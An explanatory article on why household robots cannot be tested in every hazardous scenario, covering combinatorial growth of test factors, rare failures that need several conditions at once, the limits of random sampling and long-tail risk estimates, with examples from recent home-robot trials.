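# Why home robots cannot be tested in every hazardous situation, and where the untested dangers lie

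## What is a hazard scenario, and what would it mean to test them all?

A home robot moves around a private household and does chores such as carrying dishes, folding laundry and picking toys off the floor. A program that engineers call the policy, usually a trained neural network, chooses each movement based on camera images and what a person has asked for. Before a company sells the robot, somebody has to find out whether the policy is safe. The obvious way is to test the robot in the situations it will meet, but nobody can test it in all of them, for reasons that are easiest to see in one small chore.

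### A cup on a table

Suppose a person asks the robot to put a cup on the table. The robot nearly always does this without incident. Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*, use this chore to show how an ordinary action can go wrong. In their example, the robot slightly misjudges where the table ends, the surface is slippery, and someone bumps into the table, so the cup falls.

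If the cup is empty, it breaks. If it holds hot tea and a child is sitting underneath, the child is burned. Both outcomes are harm, which here means injury to a person or animal, or damage to property. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses almost the same definition. It adds damage to the robot itself and excludes loss of privacy, unless that loss leads the robot to cause physical harm.

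A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm. A cup standing partly over the edge of a table is a hazard even if nobody goes near it. A scenario is the sequence of states that the robot, objects, room and people go through, from a starting scene to an outcome. A hazard scenario is one that contains at least one hazardous state.

Each of the many things that can vary between scenarios is called a factor, and the values a test plan allows for it are its levels. Dorofeev and colleagues sort factors into four groups: objects, robot actions, environmental conditions, and the presence and behaviour of people. A very small test plan for the cup might use one factor from each group.

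| Group | Factor | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | What the cup holds | Nothing, cold water, hot tea |
| Robot actions | How the robot grips the cup at the start | By the handle, by the rim |
| Environment | Table surface | Dry wood, wet glass, loose tablecloth |
| People | Nearest person | Nobody, a seated adult, a child running past |

A slippery table, a person bumping into furniture, and a camera estimate that is a centimetre off are each ordinary, but the cup falls when all three happen at once. This is an example of an edge case, a rare scenario in which the robot's usual behaviour fails. Edge cases are often unusual combinations of ordinary conditions.

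### The same idea in symbols

Dorofeev and colleagues also give a formal version. Let S be the set of all possible states. A scenario is a finite sequence of states

c = (s1, s2, ..., sn),

in which each state can physically follow from the one before. A function h assigns every state a number: h(s) = 1 if the state s is hazardous and h(s) = 0 if it is not. The scenario c is hazardous if h(si) = 1 for at least one of its states.

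For example, a run might have four states. In s1 the robot holds the cup in the middle of the kitchen, in s2 its arm is over the table, in s3 the cup stands partly over the edge, and in s4 the robot has walked away and the cup is still there. h is 0 in s1 and s2 and 1 in s3 and s4, so the scenario is hazardous. Nothing broke, so a tester who counted only broken cups would record the run as a success.

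The definition is simple because h takes one state at a time, but it works only if the description of that state includes every fact that affects whether it is hazardous. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and has to stop before it finishes rinsing the cloth. Later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not paint remains inside, so two scenes can be identical on camera while h is 1 for one and 0 for the other. The description of a state therefore has to include what is inside the cup and whether the cloth is clean, and a robot often cannot see either directly.

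### What one test needs

A single test has three parts: a starting scene, a run of the policy from that scene to an outcome, and a rule that separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones. The scene has one level chosen for every factor and is either built from real furniture or set up in a simulator.

The cup must end up far enough from the edge, which looks like an easy rule to check. Dorofeev and colleagues tested a similar rule in a simulator with one table and one can. They generated videos with different viewpoints and lighting, and trained a model to label single frames as safe or too close to the edge. When the model labelled a frame unsafe, it was right 99% of the time. But it caught only 69% of the unsafe frames, so a tester who relied on it would have passed almost a third of them. The dataset came from five videos and they present the experiment as a first step, so the exact percentages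 are weak evidence, but few household judgements seem easier than this one.

The simulator had a fixed definition of "too close", but a real home has none. Dorofeev and colleagues point out that a safe distance from the edge depends on the table's shape, how slippery it is and whether children or pets live in the home. What counts as "fragile" also varies, since a cup in daily use tolerates handling that could ruin an antique vase.

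Spoken requests make the rule much harder to write. Engineers can list the ways that placing a cup goes wrong if that is all the robot does, but if people may ask for anything, each new request brings its own conditions for a safe outcome. For example, a metal cup that is harmless on the table is dangerous in the microwave. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table by the cord. This run would pass a rule that forbids collisions between the arm and other objects, unless the rule's writer had also thought of cords.

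The tester also cannot judge safety by whether the robot followed its instructions or stopped when in doubt. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog and must not spill it on either. If a chair moves into its path, it should go around or stop. If a new request arrives while it still holds the drink, it should first put the drink somewhere safe. If someone orders it to hurry, it should limit its speed or refuse. The right behaviour depends on the situation, even though the requirement stays the same. Simply abandoning the chore does not remove the hazard, because the robot is still holding a hot drink.

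Tsai and colleagues conclude that a passed safety check shows only that an action satisfied one written version of the requirement, given the observations available at one moment. A robot can pass the check and still scald the dog if the written version covers people but not the dog.

### Why factories have it easier

Factory engineers avoid most of these difficulties by limiting what the robot encounters. A robot's operational domain is the set of places, tasks, users and conditions for which its maker intends it to be safe, and in a factory the engineers largely build that domain themselves. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a recent pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. For ten months in 2025, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding, moving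 more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW put up additional safety barriers and partitions. Because the request was always the same, a tester could use one rule for a correctly placed part throughout the pilot.

Very little of this applies in a home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) notes that a cleaning robot faces different objects in different places in every home. The surroundings also change within one home over a day. The people nearby have had no training, some are too young to be trained, and no fence separates them from the machine. The international standard for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, covers intended and "reasonably foreseeable" use, but it is hard to say where foreseeable use ends for a machine that takes any request.

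In September 2026 Figure also reported a trial in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that its robot had never entered. The robot had learned the three chores elsewhere. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that it finished 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, with partly finished chores counted as failures. It did best at making beds (67%) and worst at tidying toys (40%), according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review. They also measure whether the robot finished the chore, not whether it passed through a hazardous state on the way, so a robot that left a pillow against a heater could still be counted as having made the bed.

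### Home robots in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). Of these, 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres. There are still few enough in homes to list by company.

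The best-known product is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. It weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), can carry 55 pounds, and takes spoken requests. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised to begin deliveries in 2026. In May 2026, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that a new factory in California was in full production and that 1X planned to deliver to its first private customers by the end of the year.

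How much NEO does alone is harder to establish. 1X writes on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot "works autonomously by default", but that early owners will get only "basic autonomy". If NEO has not learned a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. Cooking is blocked altogether at first, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. An article on the legal site Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60 to 70 percent but gives no source, and the figure means little without knowing whether it refers to hours, chores or movements. The clearest outside evidence is a year old. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. The head of 1X, Bernt Børnich, has since said that NEO would do most tasks by itself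 during 2026, though not very well at first.

Two other trials differ widely in how much the robots rely on human operators. Tau Robotics cleans homes in San Francisco with humanoids that operators steer in real time through the robots' cameras, with some help from AI. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* puts the fleet at eight robots, with about 160 hours of work over nearly 100 cleanings. Sunday, another American company, placed its robot Memo in 20 homes in the autumn of 2026. Memo did 121 rounds of laundry folding and handled 1,860 items, with no operator steering it for 99.8% of the working time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. That figure is impressive, but it covers one chore and comes from the company itself. Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking deposits for a two-legged home robot that it hopes to deliver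 in 2028 or later, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Remote operators affect testing as well as privacy, because a policy is tested only when it controls the robot. While a person is steering, the person supplies much of the judgement about cords, dogs and hot tea, so an hour without an accident is mostly evidence about the person. Tau's 160 hours are therefore weak evidence of how its robots would behave alone. Memo's hours do test a policy, but only at folding clothes.

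### What exhaustive testing would promise

Exhaustive testing means running every combination of levels of every factor. For the small plan above, the tester would try each content of the cup with each grip, on each surface, with each kind of person nearby. If the robot passed every run, the tester could conclude that there is no hazard scenario within this plan. Nobody would need to estimate how often children run past wet glass tables, because that combination would have its own test. If the robot failed a run, the maker would find the problem before a family did, and could then repair the policy or remove the dangerous condition from the operational domain, much as 1X has ruled out cooking for now.

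However, any factor left out of this plan, such as a lamp cord, remains untested no matter how many runs the robot passes. Similarly, Dorofeev and colleagues concluded from their experiment with the can that the main difficulty was finding the scenarios, more than teaching a safe response. Distance and friction vary continuously, so any list of levels leaves the values between them untested. The same starting scene may also end differently on a second attempt, because people don't move in exactly the same way each time and cups don't slide in exactly the same way.

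The result would also hold only for the policy that was tested. 1X advertises that NEO will learn and gain new abilities with use, and strictly speaking, the tester would have to start again after each change to the policy. No realistic plan could complete even one round. Dorofeev and colleagues expect an "astronomically large" number of configurations with only tens of objects, a handful of robot actions and a limited set of surroundings.

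## How quickly does the number of household scenarios grow?

Running every combination in the small test plan for the cup takes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 tests. At one minute each, they would take 54 minutes.

Now suppose the tester adds lighting, with four levels. Each of the 54 tests has to run in all four kinds of light, which makes 216. Adding a level to an existing factor costs much less: a fourth content for the cup, such as hot soup, would add only 18 tests to the original 54. In general, the number of combinations is

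N = L1 × L2 × ... × Lk,

where k is the number of factors and Li is the number of levels of factor i. If every factor has v levels, this becomes N = v^k. Because the number of factors is in the exponent, a plan with ten levels per factor becomes ten times longer with every factor that somebody adds.

Dorofeev and colleagues were referring to this multiplication when they called the number of household configurations astronomical. *RoboVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing mobile robots in simulation, likewise defines its test space as the product of everything that can vary in the robot, its environment and its task.

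### A worked count

The plan below uses invented round numbers for illustration. It covers a single moment in a chore, when the robot does one thing to one object with at most one person nearby.

| Factor | Levels | Scenes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 50 | 50 |
| State of the object (such as empty, full, hot or wet) | 4 | 200 |
| Position of the object | 20 | 4,000 |
| Surface under it | 5 | 20,000 |
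| Robot action | 10 | 200,000 |
| Setting of speed and grip | 9 | 1,800,000 |
| Lighting | 4 | 7,200,000 |
| Floor layout | 6 | 43,200,000 |
| Nearest person (including nobody) | 6 | 259,200,000 |
| What the person is doing | 8 | 2,073,600,000 |
| Distance to the person | 4 | 8,294,400,000 |

The total is about 8.3 billion scenes. At one minute a test, a single robot working day and night would need about 15,800 years.

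One minute is a fair guess for a short task. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) collected about 55,000 demonstrations for *RoboCasa365* by having people steer a robot in simulated kitchens, and most lasted between 10 and 60 seconds. Whole chores take longer. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 351.54 seconds for human demonstrations in a 2026 competition on 100 simulated household tasks. At that pace, the same plan would take about 92,000 years.

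A company could run many simulations at once. With 10,000 simulated robots working at the speed of real ones, it could finish the one-minute version in about 19 months. That is expensive but possible, if the company trusts the simulator.

But this plan includes only one object. Adding a second object with its own state and position multiplies the count by 50 × 4 × 20 = 4,000, to about 33 trillion scenes. The 10,000 simulated robots would then need about 6,300 years. The accident with the lamp cord and the glass pitcher requires two objects, and most real tables have more than two.

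Each scene may also need more than one run. Pasch and colleagues repeated every configuration 20 times to separate systematic failures from chance ones. Although they tested only how a robot drives around, on five indoor maps, their 5,480 configurations required more than 100,000 runs and over 1,800 hours of simulated operation.

### What real inventories contain

Judging by the largest public inventories, 50 objects is a low number. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people what they would like a robot to do for them, and turned the answers into 1,000 simulated activities. The simulator has 50 scenes, including houses, gardens, offices and restaurants, with a total of 373 rooms. It has 9,318 object models in 1,949 categories, and according to Stanford's project page, the number of objects is now above 10,000.

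Each activity involves 3 to 47 objects. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose three of the 1,949 categories, even without counting where the objects go or what the robot does with them. The inventory also leaves out every activity that requires interaction with people, because people are hard to simulate realistically. In the worked count, the three rows about the nearest person multiply the total by 192.

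Kitchens show how fast such collections grow. *RoboCasa* (2024) had 120 kitchen scenes and 100 tasks, or 12,000 pairs of kitchen and task. Its successor, RoboCasa365, has 2,500 kitchens for training and 365 tasks, or 912,500 pairs. Nasiriany and colleagues made the 2,500 kitchens by copying the floor plans of 50 real American homes and combining each plan with 50 styles of appliances, fittings and textures. Combining plans and styles this way is very useful for producing varied training data, but the same multiplication creates too many scenarios to test.

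Even machines with a narrower job than a home robot can have too many possible scenarios to test them all. In 2023 and 2024, engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas generated test scenarios for an automated passenger shuttle and an off-road military vehicle. They combined the conditions in which each vehicle would drive, the objects and events it had to respond to, and skills such as merging and changing lanes. This gave hundreds of thousands of possible scenarios in some cases, and the institute concluded that complete testing was intractable.

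Half a million one-minute simulations would take a single computer less than a year, so that conclusion applies mainly to tests with real vehicles. SwRI instead scored each test variable on factors such as how often it occurs, how hard it is to test and how bad a failure would be. It then drew a smaller set of tests, partly at random and partly by score. A home robot has far more things to do than a shuttle, including hazardous tasks such as fetching a knife.

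### Adding time

The worked count covers one action, but a chore is a sequence of actions. Suppose the robot can perform any of 10 actions on any of 50 objects at each step, which gives 500 options per step. Two steps give 500 × 500 = 250,000 sequences, and five steps give 500^5, or about 3 × 10^13. That is close to the total for two objects, even though the lighting, the layout and the people stay the same here.

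A five-step chore is short. When Li and colleagues gave a simulated robot ready-made skills such as picking, placing and wiping, cleaning a table took at least six steps, and collecting bottles and cups and throwing them away took at least 16. 500^16 is about 1.5 × 10^43.

Most of these sequences are pointless, since no robot needs to fold a knife or wipe a banana. Suppose only 20 of the 500 options make sense at each step. Five steps then give 3.2 million sequences, which one robot could test in about six years. Sixteen steps still give about 6.6 × 10^20. Removing the pointless options slows the growth, but each added step still multiplies the number of sequences by 20.

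A tester can't ignore the order of the steps either. A robot that picks up a full pan of hot oil before opening the cupboard has to open the door while holding the pan, which it could avoid by opening the cupboard first.

### Quantities and requests without a complete list

The factors so far each had a fixed list of levels. Friction, angles and timing vary continuously, so a tester has to choose a few values or draw some at random. A cup's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, three for each. Ten values for each number give a million poses, and halving the spacing between values multiplies this by about 2^6 = 64. Li and colleagues' simulator can generate an unlimited number of valid starting arrangements for the same activity.

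A few test values are often enough, because a small change in angle usually makes a small difference to the result, but this fails at thresholds. A cup on a tilted tray starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt exceeds the coefficient of friction. If that coefficient is 0.3, the cup slides at about 17 degrees, and if a little water lowers it to 0.15, the cup slides at about 9 degrees. A robot that keeps its tray within 10 degrees of level would therefore pass every dry test but could drop the cup when the tray is wet.

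Timing has thresholds too. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a pan of oil that catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds, unless the robot turns off the stove before then. A tester who tries delays of one and two minutes sees no fire. If the robot takes three minutes, the oil is already burning, and turning off the stove does not put the fire out.

Spoken requests are even harder to list. With 50 objects and 50 places, the single pattern "put the [object] [in, on or under] the [place]" gives 7,500 requests. Joining two of them with "and then" gives about 56 million. People can also add conditions, exceptions and reasons, and since any request can be made longer, the number of possible requests is unlimited. Even BEHAVIOR-1K avoids this problem. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) points out that the benchmark's 1,000 activities are predefined goals and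 that users cannot ask for whatever they like.

The growth in household scenarios undermines the usual way of finding hazards, in which engineers list a machine's functions and ask how each could go wrong. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-ended instructions give a robot an "effectively infinite functional space", so there is no complete list to start from. The paper's system uses a language model to look for hazards that arise when several risk factors combine.

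Chen and colleagues describe a robot delivering hot soup while a child plays nearby. The child runs in front of the robot, which makes an emergency stop to avoid a collision and throws soup over the child. The robot could have passed separate tests of emergency stops and soup delivery. Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios, but they combined no more than three factors to keep the work manageable.

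### Are most of these combinations impossible or equivalent?

These totals are inflated, because many combinations can't occur and many others differ only in ways that don't matter. Excluding the first group shrinks the count by a very different amount than excluding the second.

Impossible combinations are easier to remove. In BEHAVIOR-1K, an apple can be cooked or sliced but not switched on. Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Knowledgebase Website* lists the scenes compatible with each task. ElMallah and colleagues built 2,100 furnished homes from real floor plans, but a task can run only in a home that has the rooms, devices and objects it requires. For example, a task about a smoking pan needs a stove and a smoke sensor. The robot must also be able to reach the objects it has to handle.

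In the worked count, when nobody is nearby, there is no activity or distance to vary. Counting that case only once reduces the 6 × 8 × 4 = 192 combinations for the nearest person to 161, and the total from 8.3 billion to 7.0 billion.

If further constraints like this removed 99.9% of the original total, one robot would need almost 16 years to get through the remaining 8.3 million scenes, but a modest number of simulators could handle them. Adding a second object would again multiply the count by about 4,000, because almost any two household objects can end up next to each other.

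Grouping reduces the number of tests much more. A tester groups levels that should lead to the same result and tests one from each group, a method engineers call equivalence partitioning. If the tester sorts the levels of each of the 11 factors in the worked count into three groups, 3^11 = 177,147 tests remain, which one robot could finish in about four months.

This greatly reduces the number of tests, but each test now stands for about 47,000 of the original scenes. The 50 objects have to fit into three groups, which might be fragile, sharp and everything else. A metal cup would probably be grouped with the cushions under "everything else", and the tester would never find out what happens when the robot puts the cup in the microwave.

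*Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, describes how engineers at the company Kelo made such groups for a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps and has to turn them off when a person comes near. The engineers drew up a table of sensor arrangements and distances. They marked each cell by whether they were confident that the robot would detect a person (or that the light was harmless at that range), confident that it would miss them, or unsure. They then ran most of their tests in the uncertain cells and at the boundaries of those cells, where they would learn the most.

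That is a sensible way to use limited time, but it relies on the engineers' experience to identify the uncertain cells. The person-detection tests varied the person's distance, angle and posture, whether something blocked the view, and how the robot moved. Ortega and colleagues noticed that all of these tests used natural light, the same room and only one person. Nobody had listed lighting, room or number of people as factors, so in effect the plan treated all rooms as equivalent. The engineers also ran informal sessions in which a developer tried to make the robot fail, which revealed edge cases that the formal risk assessment could have missed.

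Experiments with learned policies show how hard it is to guess which differences matter. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors in a set of simulated manipulation tasks, including lighting, camera position and the wording of the instruction. The full set has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and each changes only one factor.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports one policy's success rate under different test conditions. The policy normally succeeded in 88.6% of runs. Changes in lighting lowered that rate by 1.6 percentage points, changes in the background by 1.1 and sensor noise by 0.5, so a tester could reasonably have grouped those levels together. Changing the layout of the objects lowered it by 21.3 points, and moving the camera lowered it by 78.8, to only 9.8%. A person watching the same scene from a slightly different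 place would hardly notice the change. The groups may also be wrong for another policy, because changing the background lowered the success rates of the other policies in the comparison by more.

A tester could try to check the groups by changing one factor at a time in a single ordinary scene. For the worked count, this takes only 116 tests, or about two hours, but it can show only that a difference is harmless in that scene. For example, wet glass may be no worse than dry wood until someone bumps into the table. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, 2026) tests policies on changes in objects, lighting, cameras and instructions, and describes combinations of changes as the most challenging conditions a model may face.

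A tester could be certain that two surfaces are equivalent only by comparing them with every object, action and person in the plan, which would mean running the tests that the grouping was supposed to avoid. Covering arrays are a compromise that includes every combination of only a few factors at a time, but someone still has to list the factors and their levels first.

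## Why are the dangerous scenarios rare, and why does random sampling miss them?

A company that can't test every combination can test a random sample instead. The simplest way is to let the robot do ordinary chores in ordinary homes, so that each scenario turns up about as often as it will for customers. This works well for common failures. A robot that drops one cup in 100 will almost certainly drop one in its first 500 attempts, and engineers can then find and fix the cause. The failures that remain in a finished product are mostly those too rare to appear during testing.

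### Common failures disappear first

Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out how this selection affects software in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*. If a fault makes a random test fail with probability E, the chance that it is still undetected after t tests is about e^(-Et). After 10,000 tests, a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 tests has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still being undetected. The chance is 37% for a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 tests, and 99.9% for one that does so once in 10 million.

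A large program has many faults, some much rarer than others, and testing tends to find the common ones first. Brady and colleagues show that, as a result, the chance of failure on the next test falls only as k/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and k is a constant for that program. Making failures ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as much testing. The formula agrees well with data that Ed Adams published in 1984 on faults in IBM's software.

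*Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that only about 2% of the faults in Adams's study caused most of the failures, while a third were triggered so rarely that in practice they never caused one. Fixing a few faults therefore prevents most failures. This is less reassuring for safety, because a rare failure can still injure someone badly.

The theory also assumes that testing resembles later use. Brady and colleagues note that when a team hands its tested software to another tester, the new tester often finds important bugs quickly. A home robot likewise meets new conditions in every home it enters.

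### Three conditions at once

If a slippery table alone made the robot drop cups, testers would soon notice. The failures they miss tend to need several conditions at once, like the falling cup in Dorofeev and colleagues' example. They give no probabilities for it, so the ones below are invented. If the three conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply:

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000,000.

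The table compares a test of 10,000 placements with one day's use of 100,000 robots that each place 20 objects a day.

| What happens | Probability | Times in 10,000 tests | Times per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot misjudges the edge | 1 in 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Surface is slippery | 1 in 50 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Someone bumps the table | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Misjudged edge, slippery surface | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 400 |
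| Slippery surface, bump | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Misjudged edge, bump | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | 10 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The testers see a misjudged edge, a slippery table and a bump several times each, and one pair of these conditions together about twice. If the cup falls only when all three coincide, they see no accident and could reasonably conclude that the robot copes with these conditions. Meanwhile, the fleet drops a cup this way about every five days.

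### What random trials can show

In one random trial, the chance of not seeing an event of probability p is 1 - p. If the trials are independent, the chance of not seeing it in any of n trials is (1 - p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n.

For the falling cup, p is 1 in 10 million, so 10,000 trials have about a 0.1% chance of producing the accident at least once. A 50% chance would require about 6.9 million trials. At one minute per trial, that would take one robot about 13 years, running day and night.

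One robot placing 20 objects a day would drop a cup this way about once in 1,370 years, so hardly any household would have reason to worry. But the manufacturer's fleet of 100,000 robots would do it about 73 times a year. Many of these cups would be empty or would fall on a bare floor, though the manufacturer has no control over which ones do.

Current trials are far too small to find rare dangerous events. Sunday's robot Memo handled 1,860 items in its home trial. If each item had carried a 1 in 10 million chance of a particular kind of accident, the trial would have had about a 0.02% chance of including one.

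DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* makes the same point about robots, drones and ships. DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of industrial equipment, gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds, the cars don't collide when the one in front brakes hard, so random tests based on ordinary driving consist almost entirely of safe cases. DNV recommends importance sampling, which means running the risky cases more often and correcting the results for this afterwards.

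Rare events are also missing from the data that engineers use to train a policy. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman compares severe car crashes to lottery jackpots. A Powerball ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot. A sample of a million tickets would probably contain no jackpot, and a system trained on it would have no information about the most important prize.

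### When the conditions come together

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, and in a home they often aren't. At a crowded party, guests block the robot's view of the table, spill drinks on it and bump into it.

Suppose 1 in 100 placements happens at such a party, where the robot misjudges the edge 1 time in 20, the surface is slippery 1 time in 5, and someone bumps the table 1 time in 50. All three then coincide in 1 of every 5,000 party placements. Because only 1 in 100 placements happens at a party, this adds an overall risk of 1 in 500,000, 20 times the original estimate. The fleet now drops about four cups a day.

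The overall frequency of each condition can stay the same if slippery tables and bumps are slightly less common on quiet days. An engineer who measured the three frequencies separately and multiplied them would still get 1 in 10 million. Random testing would hardly help either, since 10,000 ordinary placements would have only a 2% chance of including the accident. But the accident would happen about twice in 10,000 placements at parties, so a tester who suspects that the conditions occur together can find it quite easily.

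Dependence can also lower the risk. For example, a robot that recognises a wet table and puts the cup nearer the middle will misjudge the edge less often on wet tables, where a misjudgement matters most.

Accidents in different homes can also be linked. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, point out that all the vehicles in a fleet share the same software defects, and that storms and holidays expose many of them to the same unusual conditions at once. Many self-driving cars meet pedestrians in costume on Halloween, and home robots would similarly face thousands of parties on New Year's Eve. A fleet that averages four accidents a day might then have very few for months, followed by hundreds in one night, before the manufacturer could fix the defect.

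### One large hazard or a thousand small ones

So far we have considered only one kind of rare accident. A home robot may be prone to a great many, and how much a repair achieves depends on how many there are.

Suppose one robot has a single hazard that causes an accident in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and a second robot has 1,000 different hazards that each cause an accident in 1 of every 10 million tasks. The total risk is the same, so 10,000 trials of either robot would produce about one accident. Fixing the cause of that accident removes all of the first robot's risk but only a thousandth of the second's. The second robot's average number of tasks between accidents rises from 10,000 to about 10,010.

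If the engineers keep testing the second robot and repair every hazard they see, they need about 6.9 million trials to remove half the risk. This robot's risk has a long tail, meaning that many kinds of hazard scenario are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the risk.

Koopman (2018) makes the same comparison for self-driving cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. He imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and a maker that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the maker sees each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the maker sees only 1% of them. After the maker fixes those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

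Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Under Brady and colleagues' k/t rule, doubling the testing halves the failure rate, which is much better than Koopman's second case. Koopman also put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", a closely related term, in the title of a slide about the real world.

The comparison also assumes that each repair removes only one hazard. If all 1,000 hazards in the second robot were ways of knocking over an object near the edge of a table, a rule that keeps objects 20 centimetres from the edge might remove most of them. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that engineers can infer whole classes of unusual situations from the ones they have seen, but argues that this will help and still may not be enough.

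There is also an error in the opposite direction, because repairs don't always work. Hatton cites experiments in which one in seven software corrections was itself faulty. Engineers often can't fix a neural network by changing one faulty line, so they have to retrain the policy with new examples. Koopman cites a school district's failed attempt to help teach Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad habits are particularly hard to remove from large networks trained to handle the whole driving task.

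### Rare for whom?

Koopman defines an edge case as a situation missing from the training data, whether or not people would find it unusual. A heavy winter coat is ordinary, but it can confuse a system trained only on data collected in summer. Combinations of familiar things can also be missing. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if someone is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around.

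Similarly, a household robot may have seen thousands of tea towels and stoves, but it can safely leave a towel beside a burner only if the burner is cool.

Unusual combinations aren't always a problem. Koopman, Kane and Black use the term "corner case" for a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They call it an edge case only if it is rare and affects the system in a new way. Counting every combination as an edge case would greatly exaggerate the number of edge cases. Most of the 8.3 billion scenes in the worked count would probably be harmless, but the count doesn't show how many different dangers the rest contain.

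### Estimating the hazards nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how much of the list is still missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple method for this during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Let N be the number of events recorded so far, and N1 the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is

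N1 / N.

Suppose a company records 40 hazardous events during 20,000 tasks in test homes:

| Kind of event | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Cup left near an edge | 12 |
| Cord caught on the arm | 8 |
| Pet under the robot's feet | 6 |
| Drawer left open in a walkway | 4 |
| Ten other kinds | 1 each |

Here N1 is 10 and N is 40, so about a quarter of future hazardous events should be of kinds not in the table. Even if the company fixed all 14 known kinds perfectly, it should still expect about ten hazardous events in the next 20,000 tasks, or one in every 2,000.

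This works because the next event is in nearly the same position as an event removed at random from the record. If we remove one of the 40 events, there is a one in four chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 39, since exactly ten events are the only ones of their kind. The next event therefore has about the same chance of being a new kind.

The estimate also differs between the two robots with equal total risk. After 100,000 trials without repairs, each has had about ten accidents. The first robot's accidents are all of one kind, so the estimate is zero. The second robot's are almost certainly of ten different kinds, so the estimate is 100%, close to the true value of 99%. But after one accident, N1/N is 1 for both robots, so the estimate isn't useful until the testers have seen several accidents.

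The estimate also depends on what the company counts as one kind. If it lists cups near the edges of glass tables separately from cups near the edges of wooden ones, it will have more kinds that appear only once, and the estimate will rise. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen hazards are. If a quarter of future events are of unseen kinds, they might all be open drawers in other rooms, or they might include a fire.

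Most importantly, the test homes have to resemble the homes where customers will use the robot. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a self-driving test car that met kangaroos for the first time in Australia. The car's software estimated an animal's distance by assuming its feet were on the ground, which doesn't work when a kangaroo jumps. No analysis of data from a country without kangaroos would have predicted this. Similarly, a company that tests only in homes without toddlers can get a very low estimate of the risk and still know little about homes with them.

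The same post suggests tracking how often testers discover new edge cases. If a million miles of driving doesn't reveal a new one, further driving is probably a poor use of money, but many edge cases may remain.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that most of the available data contain very little information about dangerous events, because these events are rare and occur in an environment with a very large number of variables. They call this the curse of rarity, and argue that it does not depend on whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail.

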